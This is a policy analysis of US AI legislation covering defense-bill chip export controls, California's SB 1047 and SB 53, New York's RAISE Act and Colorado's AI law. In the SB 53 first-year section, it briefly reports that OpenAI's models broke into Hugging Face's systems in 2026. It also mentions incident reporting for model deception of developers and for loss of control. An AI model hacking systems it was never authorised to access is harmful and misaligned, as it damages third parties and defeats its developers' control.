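Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea. Republicans such as Hawley, Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, spoke against it, and Democrats had little reason to accept it without a federal standard in return. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for the provision. The final text came out a few days later without it. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

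In the same bill, the White House kept the chip provision out but failed to get the ban on state laws in. Keeping a provision out is easier than getting one in, which explains the difference more simply than the idea that Nvidia lobbied better than the AI developers and investors who wanted the ban.

### Chip controls in the defense bill of December 2026

Senate Democrats refused to take up the next defense bill in protest against the war in Iran, and a cloture vote on July 14, 2026 failed, 50 to 46. House Republicans narrowly passed their version on July 22, after adopting a rule that attached a voter identification bill to it. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voter identification bill reached him, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

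In the same month, senators moved to add three export control measures aimed at China, as Chow (2026) reported on July 17 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The measures were in a Senate amendment but not in the bill the House passed five days later, the same position the GAIN AI Act was in the year before.

The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

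The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, could have kept all three out. He agreed to them in early December, just before he led a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, which the company denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The bills had been ready for months, and according to The Business Times, the criticism of Huang and Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to back them.

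On December 8 Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released a new House text of more than 4,000 pages. It contained all three measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), but negotiators had changed them. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the MATCH Act was softer than the original but would still stop China from buying several critical tools that it can buy now. He also said the text would require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which matters because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing them.

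The House and Senate had failed to agree on a common defense bill, although the chip measures appeared to be days from passing. The same day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its own bill. In its announcement, the committee described the text as "negotiated" and did not mention chips. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's report that such a split was unprecedented and that nobody yet knew how the chambers would reconcile the two bills.

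As of December 9, the controls were in the House's text and had the consent of the Senate chairman most able to block them. Their prospects were better than the GAIN AI Act's a year earlier, because both parties were angry with Nvidia and the House had accepted measures previously missing from its text. But the two chambers could still drop the controls if they have to cut provisions to reach a deal. If they reach no deal by January 3, the whole bill expires.

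### Whether the ride is worth the price

Speed is the best reason to use a must-pass bill. The chip controls went from a July amendment to a final House text in under five months, in a year when the House Science Committee's ten AI bills apparently got no floor votes. Members also get political cover, and a president is less likely to veto a whole defense bill over one section.

The speed of must-pass bills leaves little time to find mistakes. At two minutes a page, reading the House's 4,000 pages would take 133 hours, longer than what remained of the week in which the House was expected to vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers water projects, forests, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Specialists can read the AI sections, but an error they find in a definition is very hard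 to fix because members normally have to accept or reject the final text as a whole. An ambiguous phrase like "substantially modifies" could easily become law that way.

Greene's experience also shows sponsors that members may later turn against a provision if they feel that leaders slipped it past them. The ban's opponents used its secrecy as an argument against it. A provision that has been through a hearing and a markup is harder to attack this way.

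Subject-matter rules also limit what these bills can include. Under the Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill could fund CAISI but not regulate developers directly. The ban had to be rewritten as a condition on broadband funding to comply with that rule. The defense bill is more flexible, but adding a provision requires the consent of committee chairs who may have rival bills.

A provision can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its merits. The chip controls depended on a bill that Democrats had blocked over Iran and that House Republicans had tied to voter identification. Negotiators can delete a provision without explaining why or holding a recorded vote. Reconciliation is more open, since the vote-a-rama made the ban's removal public.

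Attachment to a must-pass bill works well for a modest bill that both parties already support. H.R. 9363, the CAISI bill, won a unanimous committee vote and needs floor time more than further debate. A bill like the SAFE AI Act, with new liability rules and a power to block models, is a much worse fit because several chairs would have to approve it and its exact wording matters so much. Its sponsors could still offer a small part, such as government testing of models used by the military, for inclusion in the defense bill.

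Whatever happens to this year's bill, Democrats will chair both Armed Services committees starting in January. Their staff will choose the next bill's starting text in the first months of 2027, when outside requests are easiest for them to grant.

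## California's two attempts at a frontier AI law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two frontier AI safety bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Democrats held large majorities in both chambers both years. Because the author, governor and majority party stayed the same, the two bills make an unusually good comparison, though several other things changed between them.

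### How Sacramento differs from Washington

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposed the bill or helped write it. The Senate floor analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors under the heading "Source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

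Before each hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, points out its flaws, even minor ones, and often proposes amendments. In their analysis of an early version of SB 1047, for example, Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that the words "in 2024" had been left in a definition by accident and that Wiener would remove them.

Anyone can be listed in the analysis as a supporter or opponent by sending the committee a position letter. Two of the usual positions, "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended," show that the sender is willing to negotiate over amendments.

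Costly bills then go to the appropriations committee's suspense file. In the Assembly, the lower chamber, that means nearly any bill costing the state more than about $150,000 a year. The committee decides on the whole file at one hearing, where the chair announces which bills pass, which pass with amendments and which die. Nobody testifies and the committee doesn't have to give reasons, so the bargaining takes place in the weeks before the hearing.

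The last deadline is the end of the session. In 2024 the Legislature had to pass SB 1047 by August 31, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). A bill's final text only has to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so authors can still make large changes in the session's closing weeks, as Wiener did both times.

### SB 1047 in the committees

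Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and amended it ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Three Senate committees approved it without a no vote, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21.

The version that reached the Assembly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time. Developers had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the developers.

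For a hearing on June 18, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reviewed this text and proposed many amendments, several of them to close loopholes. A developer could have escaped most of the duties by copying its model onto different hardware, because the copy would have counted as a "derivative." The bill also required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. Citing a dictionary definition, staff concluded that this word arguably required companies only to try, so they proposed replacing it with a prohibition.

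Opponents' letters also influenced the staff, but not always as the opponents wanted. The bill exempted any model that its developer could certify as harmless before training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Staff agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer above the threshold had to assess its models. The Chamber did better on shutdowns. It complained that developers can't switch off open models that other people have downloaded, and staff limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls.

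Staff also doubted that the bill's rule on fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, could work. Under the rule, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training used. OpenAI reported that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which staff put at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff had no solution, so they let the new agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

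They also made outside audits mandatory from 2028 and put the agency under a five-member board. The committee approved the amended bill 8 to 0.

The analysis's "Author commitments" section listed six things Wiener had agreed to keep working on. By late August he had carried out at least three, by moving a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute to the University of California, expanding the board's membership and expertise, and rewriting the exemption for publicly available information. He had also promised to expand whistleblower protections, but his August amendments loosened the rules for contractors. Such promises aren't binding, but they are useful because anyone can look them up and ask the bill's author about them before the next hearing.

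### The August amendments

On July 23, while the bill was waiting for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a "support if amended" letter. The company wanted developers to publish safety plans of their own design, instead of the state prescribing safety measures in advance. If a catastrophe followed, courts would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the developer was liable. The letter listed the necessary changes section by section.

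Wicks's committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 15, with amendments that matched much of Anthropic's list. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsors, itemized them the same day in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance," and the quality of their safety plan would count as evidence of that care. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have no duties. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

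Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. The amended bill kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, although the company had asked for 15 days, and still required cloud providers to check the identity of large customers. It also still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." The company said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it wasn't certain.

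Others besides Anthropic had asked for some of these changes. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to criminal liability, and startups had objected to the pricing rule. Anthropic's contribution was a complete alternative, written in a form that staff could turn into amendments and delivered three weeks before the committee decided.

The changes satisfied few of the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI also opposed it. Criticism from House Science Committee Democrats (2024) may have hurt the bill more, because the governor was also a Democrat. They wrote to the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that the amendments had helped but that "substantial problems" remained.

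The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, with two Republicans in favor. (Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the vote as 49 to 15, presumably because a member changed sides afterward, which the Assembly allows if it doesn't alter the result.) The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine, even though the bill was now weaker.

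### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before the deadline given in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous; that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting; and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

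Wiener got SB 53 signed even though it addresses only one of the veto message's three objections, the one about evidence. Following the message literally would have meant writing a broader bill that covered smaller models and set special rules for places like hospitals or power plants. SB 53 keeps the same 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also doesn't distinguish high-risk uses from trivial ones.

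### The second bill

Newsom responded to that objection after the veto by setting up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. The group endorsed no particular bill, but recommended that companies disclose how they manage risk, that developers report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate models. It called this approach "trust but verify."

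Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, to which he could add these ideas. It began the year as a modest measure on whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it in that form, 37 to 0. In July he added the disclosure and reporting duties, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous vote therefore does not show that every senator supported a frontier AI law. Because the Senate had already passed the bill, the expanded version needed only the Assembly's approval and a final Senate vote on the changes.

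At first the Assembly made the bill stricter. In an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) pointed out that the working group had called for independent evaluation, which the bill lacked. Wiener agreed to require yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which would give the young auditing industry time to grow. He also agreed to fines that rose with the seriousness of the violation, and to lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. But the amendments also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, a cutoff Anthropic had proposed that month in its own plan. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

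On September 5, about a week before the session ended, Wiener removed much of this. For another hearing on September 11, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns." The amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a covered developer, and the state's technology department would only recommend updates to the Legislature.

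Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after these amendments. In its support letter, quoted in the September analysis, it welcomed disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the same Senate vote but lists the Assembly vote as 45 to 7. That is probably an early count, since Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call.

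| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it; the company chooses what it promises | Weakened |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No limit on release | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Dropped |
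| Outside audits | Mandatory | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job involves safety risks | Weakened |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, generally only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Smaller, but easier to impose |
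| Liability | Quality of the safety plan counts in court | No new liability for harm | Dropped |
| Cloud providers | Must check large customers | No duty | Dropped |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models | No new body; reports go to the emergency services office | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance | Public report with a summary of risk assessments | Strengthened |
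| Models in internal use | No separate report | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | New |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster | The same | Kept |

### Why Newsom signed one and not the other

SB 53's narrower scope is the obvious explanation, although narrowing a bill doesn't reliably win votes. SB 53 omits the liability rules, the power to keep models off the market and the new regulator, which were the main targets of SB 1047's opponents. But Wiener had also narrowed SB 1047 in August 2024 and still lost support in the Senate. The Senate's final votes on the two bills were almost identical, at 30 to 9 and 29 to 8, so the concessions seem to have gained him nothing there.

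They may have won him votes in the Assembly, where the yes count rose from 48 to 57. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes there, which SB 1047 never reached. The threat of an override probably didn't worry Newsom, since the Legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades. Both bills passed both chambers comfortably, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

The working group clearly made it easier for Newsom to sign a frontier AI bill, but its report doesn't explain why he signed this one. A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill based on advice he had asked for, from a panel that included a prominent critic of the first bill. But SB 53 departs from that advice in important ways. The group considered outside evaluation essential, and the final bill doesn't require it. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek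 as a small company with an influential model. In September the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning to argue against the bill.

Industry was also less united against SB 53. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 listed 19 groups opposed and two more opposed unless amended, while the September 2025 analysis of SB 53 listed five opposed and four opposed unless amended. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had moved from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended," and a leading developer was now fully in favor. These lists are a crude measure, because groups often sign letters as a bloc and are slow to update their positions. The change is still large, but it isn't really a separate explanation, because industry was friendlier largely as a result of the weaker text.

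The supporters had changed too. The state labor federation, several children's safety groups and the University of California backed SB 53, and none of them appeared on the June 2024 list. CalCompute probably helped win some of them over, since the university would host the cluster if possible and labor organizations would get three of the 14 seats on the group planning it.

Timing is the hardest explanation to test. In 2024 Newsom could point to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. By September 2025 Congress had passed no AI safety law and had come close to banning state ones. More developers had also published their own safety frameworks, so a law requiring such frameworks meant less extra work for those companies.

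New York offers some evidence about which change mattered. Its governor had no expert panel, yet she used SB 53 as the template when she rewrote her own state's stricter bill. That suggests the text itself appealed to governors, although she may simply have found it safer to copy a law that another Democrat had signed. Nobody can separate the causes with confidence, because there are only two California bills to compare and four things changed between them. The most plausible explanation is that the weaker text mattered most, and that the working group gave Newsom a respectable way to change his mind.

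### Whether the second law gave away too much

In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) argues that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and removed important safety and liability provisions. The committee's list of September amendments supports much of this. A $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned. The law's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

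The whistleblower clause shows how much a late change to a definition can matter. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who learns that the company has hidden a dangerous test result isn't covered, and neither is an outside tester hired to probe the model. Both may have some protection under California's general whistleblower laws, but those mostly apply to reports of illegal conduct or unsafe workplaces, and releasing a risky model may be neither. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) has a harsh title, since safety staff do gain some protection, but the people the amendments left out are often the ones with the least to lose by speaking up.

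In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that under a law based on disclosure alone, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. It wanted "harder incentives" such as liability. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which creates no new liability for harm. A company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its published plan, but it writes the plan itself and can weaken it at any time by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

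Defenders of SB 53 reply that it turned voluntary promises into legal duties. Anthropic argued in a 2025 letter that without the law, competition would push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans, whereas the European Union's AI Act has companies send them privately to a regulator. SB 53 was also the first law anywhere to require reports when a model dangerously deceives its developer.

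The more practical reply is that SB 1047 protected nobody, because it never took effect. That is a fair defense of the July bill, which already lacked most of what Newsom had rejected, but a weaker defense of the September amendments. Nobody outside the governor's office knows whether he would have vetoed SB 53 for requiring audits from 2030 or for protecting contractors who were whistleblowers. Wiener's caution is understandable, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and only a week remained in the session, but he may have conceded more than he needed to.

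### SB 53 in its first year

Most of SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law's first real test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident and that Wiener has called the omission a mistake.

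The gap comes from the list of incidents developers must report. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted loss of control that damaged property. Under that wording, OpenAI might well have had to report the break-in to the state within 15 days, depending on whether Hugging Face's losses qualified. The September amendments removed the property damage wording along with other provisions, and its removal got far less attention than that of the audits.

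The fixed computing threshold could leave a larger gap in coverage over time, as could the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The September amendments excluded models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable, and only the Legislature can change that number.

It is too early to say whether the law has made any company safer. Incident reports, whistleblower complaints to the attorney general and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency services office and the attorney general must each publish anonymous totals every year, starting January 1, 2027. The technology department's first recommendations on the definitions are due by the same date and will give Wiener's successors an official reason to revisit the law.

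*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report coauthored by Cuéllar, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. The law has already affected policy elsewhere. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The Illinois law requires a yearly outside audit similar to the one Wiener gave up.

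## Signature, veto and rewriting after passage

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have stopped companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, demanded a rewrite in return for her signature, and the legislature, also controlled by Democrats, agreed. The rewritten law has the same name but doesn't restrict releases.

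After both chambers pass a bill, the governor or president can still veto it. Sponsors who have spent a year on a bill would usually rather change it than lose it, so the governor or president can also ask for amendments. Legislators can also rewrite a signed law before it takes effect, as Colorado's did with its AI law.

### What an executive can do to a bill

Many of an executive's demands never become public. A governor's staff may tell a sponsor during drafting that a liability clause must be removed, and the sponsor then deletes it through a committee amendment that he presents as his own. If private warnings fail, the executive can threaten a veto openly. The White House often does this in a short document called a Statement of Administration Policy, which it sends to Congress around the time of a floor vote.

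In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron found that Congress usually made concessions after a veto threat, and that these concessions made a veto less likely. Presidents also gain when Congress is unsure what they would sign, because it may concede more than it has to. Wiener may have done the same with SB 53.

A veto is a crude tool because it leaves in place a status quo that the executive may also dislike. The president must accept or reject a whole bill, but some governors, including those of Illinois and Virginia, can return it with specific changes for the legislature to accept or reject.

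### How New York's governor rewrites bills

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if it arrives when the legislature is out of session. But it sets no deadline for the legislature to send the bill. If the Senate passed the bill first, as with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can have it held back, and by long custom legislators wait until the governor asks for it. MultiState gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023, which Hochul requested on December 22 and vetoed.

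For a controversial bill, this means up to six more months of lobbying, aimed mostly at the governor. She can use that time to negotiate chapter amendments, which are changes that legislative leaders promise to pass in a separate bill after she signs the original. According to MultiState, Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any previous governor. No law compels the legislature to keep these promises, but it has never broken one. If it did, it would find it hard to win the next governor's signature by promising later changes.

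The strictness scale from the discussion of pivotal voters shows how much power chapter amendments give a governor. Suppose her ideal is 30, the status quo is 0 and the legislature passes a bill at 55. If she could only sign or veto, she would sign, because 55 is closer to her ideal than 0 is. With chapter amendments she can ask for 30 instead, and a sponsor whose ideal is 80 will agree, because 30 is closer to 80 than 0 is. Legislators can get more than 30 only if the governor would also lose something by vetoing the bill.

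### The RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed on June 12, 2025. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains this term as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a chemical or biological weapon. Bores told IAPP that companies had made voluntary safety commitments and then behaved in ways that "didn't add up to those commitments."

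The bill reached Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She opened negotiations by proposing to replace its whole text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. She treated this as her best offer, the legislators refused it, and the talks seemed stuck for a while.

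The legislators eventually got more than Hochul had offered. One likely reason is that a copy of California's SB 53 was worth little to them. The biggest developers would have to follow that law from January anyway, so New Yorkers would have lost less from a veto than it seemed. Hochul also had a reason to want a law. When she signed the bill, she wrote on X that she cared about protecting people from AI and that the federal government did not, which would have been awkward to claim after a veto.

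She signed the bill on December 19, 2025. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications." Her objection had merit, since a company can't easily tell when a risk becomes "unreasonable." But the agreement removed the release ban instead of defining its terms.

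Hochul signed the bill as it had passed in June. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that this text still defined covered developers by computing costs, a definition everyone involved had already agreed to drop. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, the day before their new session began, and finished passing it on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27. The "clarifications" in the amending law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeal the entire article passed in June and replace it with a new one.

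The table compares the June bill and the final law with SB 53, the basis of Hochul's first offer. Most of the details come from Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same penalties.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
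|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release | No limit on release |
| Large developers covered | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
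| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required | Required |
| State oversight | Homeland security and emergency services division | Emergency services office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, able to write rules |

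The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, and a company must also report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. According to City & State, they also changed the wording on safety plans so that developers must explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's version had "approach." A detailed description of a company's procedures makes it easier to catch the company breaking them.

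The new office may be the most valuable gain. It can write rules, charge developers fees to fund its work, and consider additional reporting requirements. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement that names certain owners, among others. In California, only the legislature can update SB 53's definitions, whereas New York's office can at least ask for new information when the technology changes, if its leaders, who answer to the governor, choose to.

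The losses were larger. Without the release ban, a developer can conclude that its model is dangerous, publish that conclusion and release the model anyway. The switch from a computing-cost test to a revenue test leaves out companies that have raised billions from investors but sold little. City & State adds that the cost test would have reached Chinese developers with low revenue, though only if they had spent more than $100 million on computing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from 6 percent of annual revenue to 0.6 percent.

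Legislators, rather than Hochul, probably removed the whistleblower protection that the final law lacks. Cooley lists it among the provisions that the March law removed, but the June bill, also on the New York State Senate's website, has no section on whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places that protection, along with outside audits, in earlier drafts.

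Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." Both claims were fair in December 2025, but the law was much closer to SB 53 than to the bill they had passed. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the chapter amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce conflicting state rules. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), accuses tech lobbyists and investors of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill.

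Advocates in New York should therefore budget for a second campaign after the final vote. They should also tell the sponsors in June which clauses matter most to them, because by December the governor's staff and a few legislators will be bargaining over those clauses in private, sometimes for only a few days.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, so it isn't an AI safety law in the sense used here. But its history shows that a law can still be rewritten after it is signed.

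Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it in 2025, before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Legislators tried in the 2025 regular session but couldn't agree. Polis then called a special session, partly to deal with the AI law, and they agreed only to delay it to June 30, 2026.

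Pressure on the law kept growing in 2026 as companies complained about its cost and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. The Trump administration was also trying to override state AI laws. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the original law that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler reports. A bipartisan committee recommended a narrower law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the legislature passed one, SB 26-189, in May. Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

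The replacement drops the yearly impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It still requires telling people about automated decisions and keeping records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that it removes many important safety and testing requirements. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

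Industry opposition was only one reason the law was replaced. Polis had doubts from the day he signed it, and the replacement had support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, was a sponsor of both laws. The long wait also helped the original law's opponents. No company had spent much on complying, and no Coloradan had used the law to challenge a decision, so few people stood to lose anything from its repeal.

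The SAFE AI Act faces the same risk, since its current draft would delay most duties for 18 months. Companies need time to prepare for some of these duties, such as hosting government evaluators, but much less time to start reporting incidents. The sponsors could have incident reporting begin within weeks, so that opponents would have to argue for repealing a working system.

### Bargaining with a president who opposes the bill

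In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as Roll Call reported. Opposition like this discourages his party's leaders from scheduling a bill.

It also changes what sponsors write. In *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Thune, who was then negotiating his own bill with Klobuchar, said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. After a private talk with Trump, he concluded that the president was "not really dug in" and mainly wanted companies, not the government, to work out how to secure their systems. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that Thune's bill let companies opt into testing before release. That would suit Trump, but Democrats wanted mandatory testing, and Thune needed their votes to reach 60, so making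 the bill more acceptable to Trump made cloture harder. Trump's views don't fully explain the bill's light touch, because Thune had been working on versions of it with Klobuchar since before Trump returned to office.

Cantwell also wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, but Thune worried that this would give the executive branch too much power. Trump, who controls the department, could also leave the rules unwritten. Democrats who expect that should put the most important requirements in the statute, even though they will be harder to update there than in department rules.

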